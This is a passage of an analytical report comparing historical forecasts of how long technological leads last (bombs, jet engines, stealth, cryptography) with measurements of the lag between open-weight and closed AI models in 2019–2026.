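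The J-20 entered service in late 2016, according to *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick 2026). That was about 7.5 years after Gates's June 2009 forecast, which implied at least 10.6 years, so the duration ratio is at most 0.7. The ratio for the estimate of service around 2018 is about 0.8. Collins and Erickson were more accurate in January 2011, when they saw a "substantial possibility" that the J-20 would be ready before 2018.

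Gates's 2011 revision was good. Western sources estimated that China had built about 50 J-20s by the end of 2019, so his figure for 2020 was almost exactly right. His figure of a couple of hundred by 2025 was somewhat too low, by an amount that depends on the method of counting. Observers concluded from construction numbers painted on the aircraft that China had at least 200 by late 2022. Janes, using satellite images of air bases, counted about 195 in mid-2024. The ratio for reaching 200 is therefore between 0.8 and 0.9.

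Recent counts also disagree. In September 2025, The Aviationist (2025) reported a sighting of the 300th J-20, again identified by its construction number. Andreas Rupprecht, a longtime observer of Chinese military aviation, told Newdick that China had probably received about 500 by mid-2026. At the estimated production rate of 120 a year, a fleet of 300 in September 2025 would have grown to only about 400 by mid-2026. Either China already had well over 300 J-20s in September 2025, or production has sped up, or 500 is too high. In all three cases, "a few hundred" was a fair forecast for 2025, while "a handful" was too low.

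Gates's forecast for the United States was further off. He expected it to have about 1,700 fifth-generation fighters in 2025. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) lists 526 F-35As and 153 F-22s in the Air Force. Newdick puts the number of F-22s at 185, of which 143 are assigned to combat units. The Navy and Marine Corps have perhaps another 300 F-35s, for a total of around 1,000 fighters. Gates's June forecast implied that the United States would have five or six times as many as China, but it has between two and a little over three times as many. Slow American production contributed at least as much to the smaller ratio as fast Chinese production did.

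Chang and Dotson (2012), in *Indigenous Weapons Development in China's Military Modernization*, examined why new Chinese weapons kept surprising Americans. They blamed Chinese secrecy, outdated views of China's defence industry and too little attention to Chinese technical journals, even though Lockheed had earlier benefited from a translated Soviet book. But they found no consistent pattern of underestimation. For example, American officials had followed China's anti-satellite weapon closely before its successful test in 2007.

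### Whether complexity protects a lead

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), by Andrea and Mauro Gilli, argues that weapons have become so much more complex since the late nineteenth century that the best ones are now harder to copy overall, even though hacking and the global trade in components should make copying easier. Scholars of international relations had generally assumed that a country gains from being behind, because it can copy the leader's research instead of paying for its own. The paper supports its argument by comparing China's attempts to imitate American stealth fighters with Germany's naval race against Britain before the First World War.

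Perry called stealth "a complex synthesis" of many techniques, and an Air Force general at the same press conference said that designers had to give up some desirable features to get others. As with turbine blades, someone copying a stealth aircraft can't see its designers' failed attempts. According to the CIA's 1984 paper, much of the progress in radar-absorbing materials had come from trial and error. By 2011 the United States also had almost three decades of experience maintaining stealth aircraft, and its designers consulted experienced crew chiefs.

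China had help from espionage. In 2007, hackers allegedly traced to China began stealing several terabytes of data on the F-35. Collins and Erickson also noticed that the front of the J-20 resembles the F-22. But the J-20 flew less than four years after the theft began, so its designers had probably already settled its basic shape. The stolen data may have been more useful for electronics and later aircraft.

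Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis' article in a published exchange, *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). One difficulty for the Gillis' view is that China does not need an aircraft as good as the F-22, because a large number of somewhat worse aircraft might be enough in a war near its own coast.

Since that exchange, China has built such a fleet. *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the 50 or so J-20s of 2020 as relatively immature. Production rose from about 20 a year then to about 120 a year by late 2025, when factories were making an improved model with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones. RUSI expects China to have around 1,000 J-20s by 2030. China also has a second type, the J-35, which the aircraft carrier Fujian launched by electromagnetic catapult during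 sea trials (Balestrieri 2026, *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters*). Complexity seems to have delayed the first Chinese stealth fighter much more than it limited production afterwards.

The Gillis could reply that their claim was about performance, which numbers don't settle. No reliable figure for the J-20's radar cross-section is public. Gates said in January 2011 that there was "some question about just how stealthy" it was, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In 2022 General Kenneth Wilsbach, then commander of American air forces in the Pacific, said the J-20 was "not anything to lose a lot of sleep over", but he admitted that his service had had little chance to assess it, and commanders have reasons to sound confident.

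The dates give a clearer picture of how far behind China has been:

| Milestone | United States | China | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of any stealth aircraft | December 1977 | January 2011 | 33 years |
| Any stealth aircraft in service | October 1983 | Late 2016 | 33 years |
| First flight of a stealth fighter for air combat | August 1990 | January 2011 | 20 years |
| Stealth fighter for air combat in service | December 2005 | Late 2016 | 11 years |
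| Flight of a next-generation demonstrator | By September 2020 | By December 2024 | About 4 years |

The 33-year lead makes China look slower than it was, because China skipped the F-117's generation and went straight to a fighter. The United States also took 15 years to get the F-22 from its first prototype flight into service, while China took less than six for the J-20. Measured between the dates these two fighters entered service, the American lead was about a third as long as when measured from Have Blue.

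The last row is the least certain. An American official announced in September 2020 that a demonstrator for the next generation had flown, and two Chinese designs appeared in public in late 2024. Both countries may have flown theirs earlier in secret, and nobody outside the programmes can tell whether the aircraft are comparable. If the dates are roughly right, though, China is now following much more closely than it did with the F-22. That would be hard to reconcile with a strong version of the Gillis' argument, since these aircraft are presumably more complex than the last generation.

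### Countering stealth

A rival can also reduce the value of stealth aircraft without building any, by learning to shoot them down. In 1980 Brown expected stealth to defeat any defences the Soviets could deploy during the rest of that decade. After that he expected countermeasures, and then ways around them, with the balance remaining strongly in the attacker's favour.

American experts were already considering such countermeasures in 1986. The magazine article from that year described a worry that Soviet satellites would photograph the future B-2 bomber on the ground and capture its shape. Ordinary air traffic radars might also detect the bomber on training flights so often that someone could work out its typical echo. The article suggested setting up an American team to invent and test defences against the bomber before the Soviets did.

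Stealth aircraft never faced the Soviet Union's own air defences in combat. In the 1991 Gulf War, F-117s flew more than 1,200 missions against Iraq, which had Soviet and French air defences, without a loss. On 27 March 1999, a Yugoslav missile battery near Belgrade shot down an F-117 with an S-125, a Soviet missile design from the early 1960s.

The battery's commander, Zoltán Dani, later explained that he had used an old long-wave radar to find the aircraft's rough position. He then switched on his guidance radar for only a few seconds at a time, so that NATO aircraft could not attack it. NATO had also made his job easier by flying predictable routes.

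Ufimtsev's theory helps explain why long waves worked. It applies to objects that are large compared with the radar's wavelength, and a tilted panel reflects like a mirror only under that condition. If the waves are about two metres long, a tail fin is only a wavelength or two across and scatters them in many directions, whatever its tilt. Such waves can't locate an aircraft precisely enough to guide a missile, so Dani also needed a second radar with shorter waves. That radar could detect the F-117 at close range, because an echo becomes 10,000 times stronger when the distance falls to a tenth.

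In a prepared statement in 1980, Brown claimed that stealth aircraft "cannot be successfully intercepted with existing air defense systems". If read literally, the statement was wrong, because the S-125, which later shot one down, already existed in 1980. His forecast about the rest of the 1980s was more accurate. It covered a little over nine years, and the first combat loss came after 18.6 years, about twice as long.

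The first successful countermeasure came 15 years after the F-117 entered service, less than half the time China took to field a stealth aircraft. But losing one aircraft did not end the American advantage. The US Air Force flew the F-117 until 2008 and bought hundreds of newer stealth aircraft. China, which has strong reason to study defences against stealth, is building about 120 J-20 stealth fighters a year, so its air force presumably expects stealth to remain useful.

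The lost F-117 may also have helped other countries match the technology. Davor Domazet-Lošo, who was Croatia's military chief when the plane was lost, told the Associated Press in 2011 that Chinese agents had gone around the area buying pieces of the wreck from farmers. Samples of its skin could have shown Chinese engineers what the Americans used to absorb radar waves. The pieces would have been less help with the shape, because the F-117 had flat panels due to the limits of 1970s computers. China's J-20, which first flew almost 12 years after the crash, has a curved body.

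## What set the length of each lead

The table below compares the main forecast in each case with what happened. Actual durations run from the date of the forecast. Jet engines and stealth aircraft have two rows each, because the Soviet Union and China had very different results.

| Case | Milestone | Main forecast | Actual duration | Duration ratio | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | First Soviet test | CIA, July 1948: most probably mid-1953 | 1.2 years | 0.23 | Too late |
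| Hydrogen bomb | Soviet test of November 1955 | Atomic Energy Commission, November 1949: at least 3 years | 6.0 years | 2.0 | Too early |
| Jet engines (Soviet Union) | Quantity production of Nene copies | Bevin, 1946: 3–5 years | At most 3.3 years | 0.7–1.1 | About right |
| Jet engines (China) | Mass production of a fifth-generation engine | Collins and Erickson, June 2011: 5–10 years | At least 15.4 years | At least 1.5–3.1 | Too early |
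| Cryptography | RSA found outside government | None | 3 years 4 months after GCHQ found it | None | – |
| Stealth (Soviet Union) | First flight of a stealth aircraft | CIA, 1984: a programme "could be well along" | About 25 years, by Russia | None | Too early |
| Stealth (China) | Stealth fighter in service | Gates, June 2009: none by 2020 | 7.5 years | At most 0.7 | Too late |

The forecasters erred in both directions. The geometric mean of the five ratios, using the middle of each range, is about 0.9, so the forecasts had hardly any overall tendency to expect rivals too late or too early. But the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about two. These figures are rough, because two of the ratios are only limits and a different choice of main forecast would change them.

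The CIA's two mistakes about the Soviet Union were opposite but had a similar cause. Both times, the analysts knew a lot about one thing the Soviets needed, uranium in 1948 and radar theory in 1984, and relied too heavily on that knowledge.

### Information, examples and proof

Espionage helped a rival most with the atomic bomb. The Soviets stole so much material that reading it all must have been a large job. *Notes on Dark Sun* quotes a September 1944 letter in which Kurchatov told Beria about a new batch of about 3,000 pages. After the war, a physicist who joined the secret police's atomic espionage department found about 10,000 pages in its safes. Yet Holloway's estimates of when the Soviets would have built a bomb without spies imply that espionage saved them only about one to three years.

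The hydrogen bomb is the best evidence that espionage does not always shorten a lead. Fuchs gave the Soviets what the Americans believed about the bomb in 1946, most of which was wrong. He could not pass on a working design because the Americans did not have one yet.

Published science was enough for researchers at Stanford and MIT to end GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography without access to the British work. Publication made much less difference in stealth. The American lead lasted 33 years, even though Ufimtsev's theory had been public since 1962 and, according to the Gillis in The Diplomat, American engineering professors have published technical work on the subject since the 1980s. Engineers can use Ufimtsev's theory to calculate radar echoes, but they still have to build an aircraft, whereas a programmer needs little more than a description of RSA to use it.

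Of the countries that bought or captured an example of a rival's technology, the Soviet Union gained the most, from the Rolls-Royce Nene jet engine, because even a bad copy was better than its other engines. China gained the least. It owned the Russian AL-31 jet engine for years without matching it.

Proof of feasibility had its clearest effect in August 1945, when Stalin ordered an all-out programme two weeks after Hiroshima. It also influenced later countries. Many people in France had thought only a superpower could build an atomic bomb, until Britain tested one in 1952. The French government committed to building nuclear weapons two years later.

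Stealth is again the strongest evidence against this factor. The Gulf War of 1991 showed that stealth aircraft worked, but almost 20 years passed before another country flew a stealth fighter. Proof that a technology works shortens a lead only if doubt was holding the rival back.

### Tacit knowledge

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented. They argued that making the weapons depends on tacit knowledge, the skill gained by doing the work. Even if the documents survive, that skill is lost when the people who have it die, unless others keep practising it. They suggested that after perhaps two generations without bomb-making, a country would almost have to invent the weapon again. Their argument, which appears as a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, also implies that a rival with stolen plans will have to repeat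 much of the leader's work.

The physicists at Los Alamos badly underestimated the work needed to build an atomic bomb. The basic idea was in place by April 1943, and Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, told a friend that building one would be easy once they had the plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory provided for six theoretical and 12 experimental physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of their work was practical, such as learning to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles.

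MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the size of the actual explosion was within 25 percent of it. They relied on judgment for the rest. A newcomer took about five years to become useful, and one designer tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook but couldn't.

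More than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them helped write a manual from memory for copying the Nagasaki bomb. Britain still took five years to build its own, longer than the Manhattan Project had taken. In 1944 planners had expected a research establishment for both reactors and weapons to need fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The British team never learned to cast the explosive blocks in exactly the right shape, and filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

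Pakistan reportedly received a tested bomb design from China and needed several years to master it. Iraq started in the mid-1970s and bought foreign furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras. It still had no bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people and partly because Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

MacKenzie and Spinardi raised many of the objections themselves. Some of the designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a motive to stress what only testing could teach. Every foreign programme except, in part, Israel's had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. As far as anyone knows, each country's first test succeeded, which is surprising if the missing skills were so important. The two failures that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe happened at Livermore, the second American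 laboratory, whose designers could read everything Los Alamos had written. But those designers had deliberately tried a new material, so the failures are little evidence of how hard it is to copy an existing design.

The hydrogen bomb also fits the argument badly. Three of the four countries that later went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb did so faster than the United States had.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that in the 1960s Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and that they succeeded. This also counts against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, though they could fairly answer that the three never had to build the bomb. They conceded in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that someone willing to take short cuts might make a crude bomb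 fairly quickly, and that South Africa had to some extent done so.

Britain took about a year longer than the Soviet Union to build the bomb, even though it had people who had worked at Los Alamos and the Soviet Union had only documents. This suggests that personal skill was not the main obstacle, but a difference in staffing weakens the evidence. Other British organizations were reluctant to release skilled staff to the bomb project, which would have been unthinkable under Stalin.

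In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's own journal, Dennis concludes more modestly that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. The evidence supports that much. He adds that tacit knowledge tends to get built into machines. In the 1930s a laboratory that wanted a cyclotron often had to hire someone who had built one at Berkeley, whereas now it can buy a particle accelerator. A lead that rests on tacit knowledge may therefore weaken with time, even if the leader keeps every secret.

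Of the five cases, China's jet engines are the best evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, because Chinese engineers had complete engines as examples and still struggled to make reliable parts. Encryption is the strongest evidence against its importance, because anyone can run a copy of a secure program, even though writing one takes skill.

### Materials, complexity and effort

The U.S. lead in atomic bombs depended on physical inputs. Building the American plutonium reactors took 45,000 workers at the peak, and a shortage of uranium delayed the Soviet ones. But a lead can also last a long time without physical obstacles. Differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, required only resources that universities had. IBM and the NSA kept it secret for about 16 years, almost four times as long as the atomic monopoly lasted.

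In *Why China has not Caught up yet*, the Gillis attribute the slow spread of the best modern weapons to their complexity. Stealth aircraft are their strongest example. They write in War on the Rocks that extremely small imperfections can cause a whole modern aircraft to fail or make it vulnerable to countermeasures, so a copy that is almost right may be nearly useless. But the hydrogen bomb is more complex than the atomic bomb it contains, and the Soviets took less time to follow the Americans with the hydrogen bomb than with the atomic bomb. The Gillis could object that both bombs were simple compared with an F-22, and their claim is about recent weapons. Even so, greater complexity doesn't reliably mean a longer lead.

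The rival's effort explains the length of a lead more than any other single factor. The Soviet Union built its own atomic bomb four years after the United States, despite starting with a ruined economy and very little uranium. It never built a stealth aircraft, although it had the theory before anyone else, a huge aircraft industry, and more than a decade of peace after Have Blue flew. The clearest difference is that it gave the bomb priority over nearly everything else and had much less use for stealth.

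Great effort did not always end a lead quickly, and China's work on engines is the clearest example among the five cases. China worked on the WS-15 from the 1990s and had plenty of money, though it could also buy Russian engines in the meantime. Iraq's bomb programme also had high priority and ample funds. In cryptography, by contrast, a few academics with ordinary research grants ended GCHQ's lead without knowing it existed.

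### Bostrom's technology races

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that would far surpass human intelligence, includes a table of when countries acquired six strategic technologies. The rows below list the first two countries to acquire each technology and the approximate lag he gives between them.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
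| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

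Bostrom infers that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. He uses this range to ask whether one AI project could get decisively ahead of the others. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within weeks, the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else had started. If the change took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. For anything in between, he thinks either outcome is possible.

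Some of the lags depend heavily on which milestone is used. The hydrogen bomb's 36 months must run to the Soviet test of November 1955, though the table gives the year as 1953. The one-month lag for spaceflight runs from Yuri Gagarin's orbital flight to Alan Shepard's suborbital flight in May 1961. The lag is ten months if it runs to the first American orbital flight, in February 1962.

The shortest lags also have little to do with copying. The United States was already preparing its own satellite when the Soviet Union launched the first one in October 1957, and it followed four months later, too soon to have copied the Soviet rocket. When both sides are working on a technology at the same time, the lag mostly shows how evenly matched they were beforehand. It is a poor guide to how long a country needs if it starts only after seeing the leader succeed.

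All six technologies come from the contest between the superpowers, so Bostrom's range is best read as the usual lag when a capable rival is trying hard to develop the same technology. The 33-year lead in stealth falls well outside that range, probably because for much of that time nobody was competing to build it. Bostrom also mentions much longer leads from earlier history, such as China's monopoly on silk, which lasted over 2,000 years.

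### From the second holder to wide spread

A monopoly ends when a second country succeeds, but decades may pass before a third does. According to Bostrom's table, the second country achieved human spaceflight within a month of the first, and the third, China, did so in 2003, 42 years later.

President Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons shows how badly a forecast can go wrong if the forecaster expects later countries to acquire a technology in as quick succession as the early ones did. At his news conference in March 1963, Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. By the end of that decade, six countries had tested a nuclear device, Israel probably had the bomb, and South Africa had built or was about to build its first, for a total of eight at most. Bostrom's table, which runs to 2014, lists only ten countries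 that had ever built one.

He forecast 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Almost 64 years after he spoke, there are still fewer than 15, so the duration ratio for that forecast is at least 5, compared with 0.23 for the CIA's forecast of the first Soviet bomb.

The test-ban and non-proliferation treaties probably limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons, but the motives of the countries that didn't build them were at least as important. According to Gordin, the physicists Seitz and Bethe thought in 1946 that Sweden, Switzerland and Argentina might make atomic weapons. None of the three did. The Soviet Union was the first to follow the United States because it had the strongest reason to, so its speed was a bad guide to how soon other countries would build the weapons.

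Encryption spread more easily than nuclear weapons because a person who wanted PGP only had to copy a file, while each new nuclear power had to build its own reactors or enrichment plants. A treaty like the nuclear one could not have limited encryption to ten users.

A technology that is easy to copy can spread to everyone at once, but only if people want it. Researchers at MIT discovered RSA in 1977, 14 years before the release of PGP in 1991. For much of that time, few people owned a computer that could comfortably run a program like PGP, and fewer thought they needed such a program.

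### More causes than cases

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of eight factors. The Soviet atomic project had spies, the Smyth Report, captured uranium, proof that a bomb would work and Stalin's full support all at once, so no one can tell how much each one affected the date of the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet stealth effort lacked several of these advantages, so its failure doesn't show which one was essential.

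The rivals also had different motives. Stalin feared an American attack, the Stanford researchers wanted to publish, and China wanted a better engine than the one it could already buy. Because the Soviet Union was a rival in four of the five cases, some of the apparent rules about technology may be true only of the Soviet Union.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of early attempts to put atomic energy under international control, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) face a similar problem in drawing lessons from a single case. Because one large shock could have changed the whole outcome, they recommend learning from the many decisions within the episode instead of from how it ended. The same approach works here, since it is much easier to establish that Kurchatov dropped centrifuges after reading stolen reports than to say how many months espionage took off the American lead.

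Comparing rivals that developed the same technology also helps, because it rules out differences in the technology as a cause. By MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, France needed about five years to build an atomic bomb and China about nine. China then took three years to go from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, while France took eight. Any lasting difference between the two countries, such as wealth or industrial skill, should have favoured the same country both times. Effort can change within a few years, and China may well have tried harder on the hydrogen bomb, but finishing first is not independent evidence that it did.

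## Forecasts and measurements of leads in AI, 2019–2026

In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it held back the full model and released larger and larger versions over the following months. OpenAI's lead lasted just over six months, until 22 August, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published their own copy of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

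Outsiders waited longer for an equivalent of GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. In a 2022 study of how GPT-3 spread, Ben Cottier found that almost two years passed between OpenAI's paper of May 2020 and OPT-175B, a comparable model from Meta whose weights outsiders could get. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are needed to run it. Meta gave them only to researchers who applied, so the lead was longer if it is measured to the first comparable model that anyone could download.

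In June 2023 an investor in Delhi asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether a small team with $10 million could build a substantial AI model. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI at training such models, but that they should try anyway. In a memo leaked the month before, a Google engineer had warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source developers. Neither man gave a date, so their forecasts have no duration ratio. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model. DeepSeek had far more than $10 million, so R1 does not necessarily contradict Altman's answer.

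### How to measure a lag

Leads in AI are easier to measure than leads in bombs or jet engines, because researchers can run different models on the same tests, called benchmarks, and the models' release dates are public. Most measurements compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The most capable models have been closed and mostly American, and the best open-weight models have lately been Chinese, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of the American lead over China.

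To find the lag, take the score of an open-weight model on the day its weights came out, then look back for the first closed model that scored at least as high. The time between the two releases is the lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to releases since May 2024. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. These are some of his results, in order of release:

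| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

The lags run from roughly two to six months, with no obvious trend.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Lags measured at release are the shortest, so the average over every day of the year would be longer.

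Neither figure measures the lead of the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. No open-weight model had matched that score by 3 December, so the lead had not yet ended.

Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. By this measure, American open-weight models were nearly three months behind Chinese ones, although the United States had the best closed models. Which country leads therefore depends on whether the comparison uses closed or open-weight models.

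### Estimates by task and date

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of studies by a research group that tracks AI progress, gives several lags. The average lag on the group's combined index of general ability was three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. The lag in cyber ability (finding and exploiting flaws in software) was six to seven months in October 2026. The lag was about seven months on a test of whether models can understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

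In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber ability with two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 separate tasks, graded from novice to expert. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

In the other test, a model has to attack simulated computer networks from start to finish without help. One attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because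 it can't carry out a long plan.

The institute puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range slightly understates the lag of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study. On the simulated networks, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cyberattacks even when it was new, so V4-Pro's lag on those networks was more than seven months.

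The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6 and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The British had reached the same conclusion about cyber ability using separate tasks. By CAISI's comparisons, GLM-5.2 lagged by about four months in cyber ability and six months overall.

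Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, estimated in *The state of open source AI* (2026) that open-weight models lagged closed models by 4.4 months. It used data on the longest tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. The task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models could.

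| Source | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Separate cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Complete cyberattacks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall | 6 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
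| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall | 2 months at release, 3 on 3 December |

The American government found a shorter lag in cyber ability than overall, while Epoch AI found a longer one. The timing of the measurements may partly explain the difference. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the British institute had seen. Right after such a jump, the best open-weight model still matches the same older closed model, so the measured lag stays the same. The lag grows later if new open-weight models keep matching closed models from before the jump. GLM-5.2 came out two months after the jump, too early to show much of its effect, whereas Epoch AI's October figure is for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

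Small differences in score can also change the measured lag by months. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, a score of 151.6. GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scored 153.5. Of these two earlier models, only Gemini 3 Pro reached Kimi K2.6's score, which puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, GPT-5 would have reached its score first, and the lag would have been more than eight months. The margin of error on Kimi K2.6's score ranges from 148 to 159, although much of that uncertainty probably affects all the models alike.

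In this example, Gemini 3 Pro did better than the open-weight model that supposedly matched it. This is common because closed models improve in steps, and it makes lags look shorter than they are. Epoch AI also measured an average gap of 8 points since January 2026, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A lag of "four months" may therefore understate the difference in ability.

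The lag varies widely between tasks, which averages don't show. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 came first in a blind vote on website code, so its lag there was zero. On professional work graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 was 92 rating points ahead of Kimi K3. If these ratings work like chess ratings, the graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 percent of the time. Most of these results come from the companies that sell the models.

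### An objection to using one set of benchmarks

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, think it is a mistake to measure the whole history with one set of benchmarks. People design a benchmark to tell apart the models of their own time, and it stops being useful once nearly all models score close to the maximum. A test of short programming exercises could separate the models of 2023, but it would show no gap between those of 2026.

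They therefore divided the history of language models into three eras, which they called early scaling, reasoning and agentic. Agentic models carry out long tasks with little supervision. The researchers compared each era's models on benchmarks from that era, and ran most of the tests themselves. For the first era, they compared Meta's Llama 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on school mathematics, programming, trivia and multiple-choice questions. They found that in each new era, open-weight models took half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the era's first closed model.

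The objection is sound, and it applies most strongly to comparisons that go back several years. Indexes that combine many benchmarks of different difficulty avoid part of the problem. The halving is less certain, because three eras give only two comparisons and the boundaries between the eras are clear only in hindsight. Cloutier and colleagues also say they chose the benchmarks partly by "personal taste and popularity".

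The halving, if real, is consistent with Epoch AI's finding of a roughly constant lag, because the two analyses use different milestones. SemiAnalysis measures how long open-weight models take to match the first closed model of an era. By then, closed developers may have released several better models. Open-weight developers could therefore match each era's first model faster than they matched the previous era's and still be four months behind the best closed model.

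On this account, the gap moves in cycles, opening when one company makes a breakthrough and closing as others work out how it was done. A measurement taken soon after a breakthrough would therefore make the followers look slower than they usually are, and one taken late in the cycle would make them look faster.

A benchmark lag can also be a poor measure of usefulness. SemiAnalysis claims that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although it was only 130 days behind on Raschka's index. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but the firm is probably right that the open-weight models of 2026 replaced closed ones in paid work far more often than R1 did.

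### A forecast that the lag would vanish

On 22 June 2026, Dborin (2026), the founder of the AI company Doubleword, forecast in *Prediction* when an open-weight model would match the best closed ones. The lag between them on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026.

Dborin then repeated the analysis with all 18 benchmarks for which Artificial Analysis had data. The lag averaged just under five months over the whole period, and its trend was almost flat. Most of the improvement had come from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately.

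The forecast was for 164 days ahead. On that date, Raschka found a lag of 93 days, so the duration ratio is at least 1. The test is inexact because Raschka used the Progress Index and Dborin the Intelligence Index. Raschka avoided the Intelligence Index because its benchmarks change between versions. But both indexes come from the same company, and it would be surprising if an open-weight model had drawn level on one while three months behind on the other. According to Mozilla, the top four models on the Intelligence Index on 1 September were all closed.

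The flat average did slightly better. It implied a lag of nearly five months, almost two months more than Raschka found, while the trend line was off by three months. Dborin himself doubted the trend line and presented it mainly to show how much the result depends on the choice of benchmark. Quoting only his title would misrepresent him, as popular accounts misrepresented General Groves by leaving out his conditions.

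The figures in Mozilla's report would allow a similar forecast, though Mozilla doesn't make one. The length of task that open-weight models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up after about 11 months, in summer 2027. But the lag can reach zero only when somebody publishes the weights of a model that matches every closed one, and we can't predict from these trends whether anyone will want to do that.

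### How soon rivals would match Claude Mythos Preview

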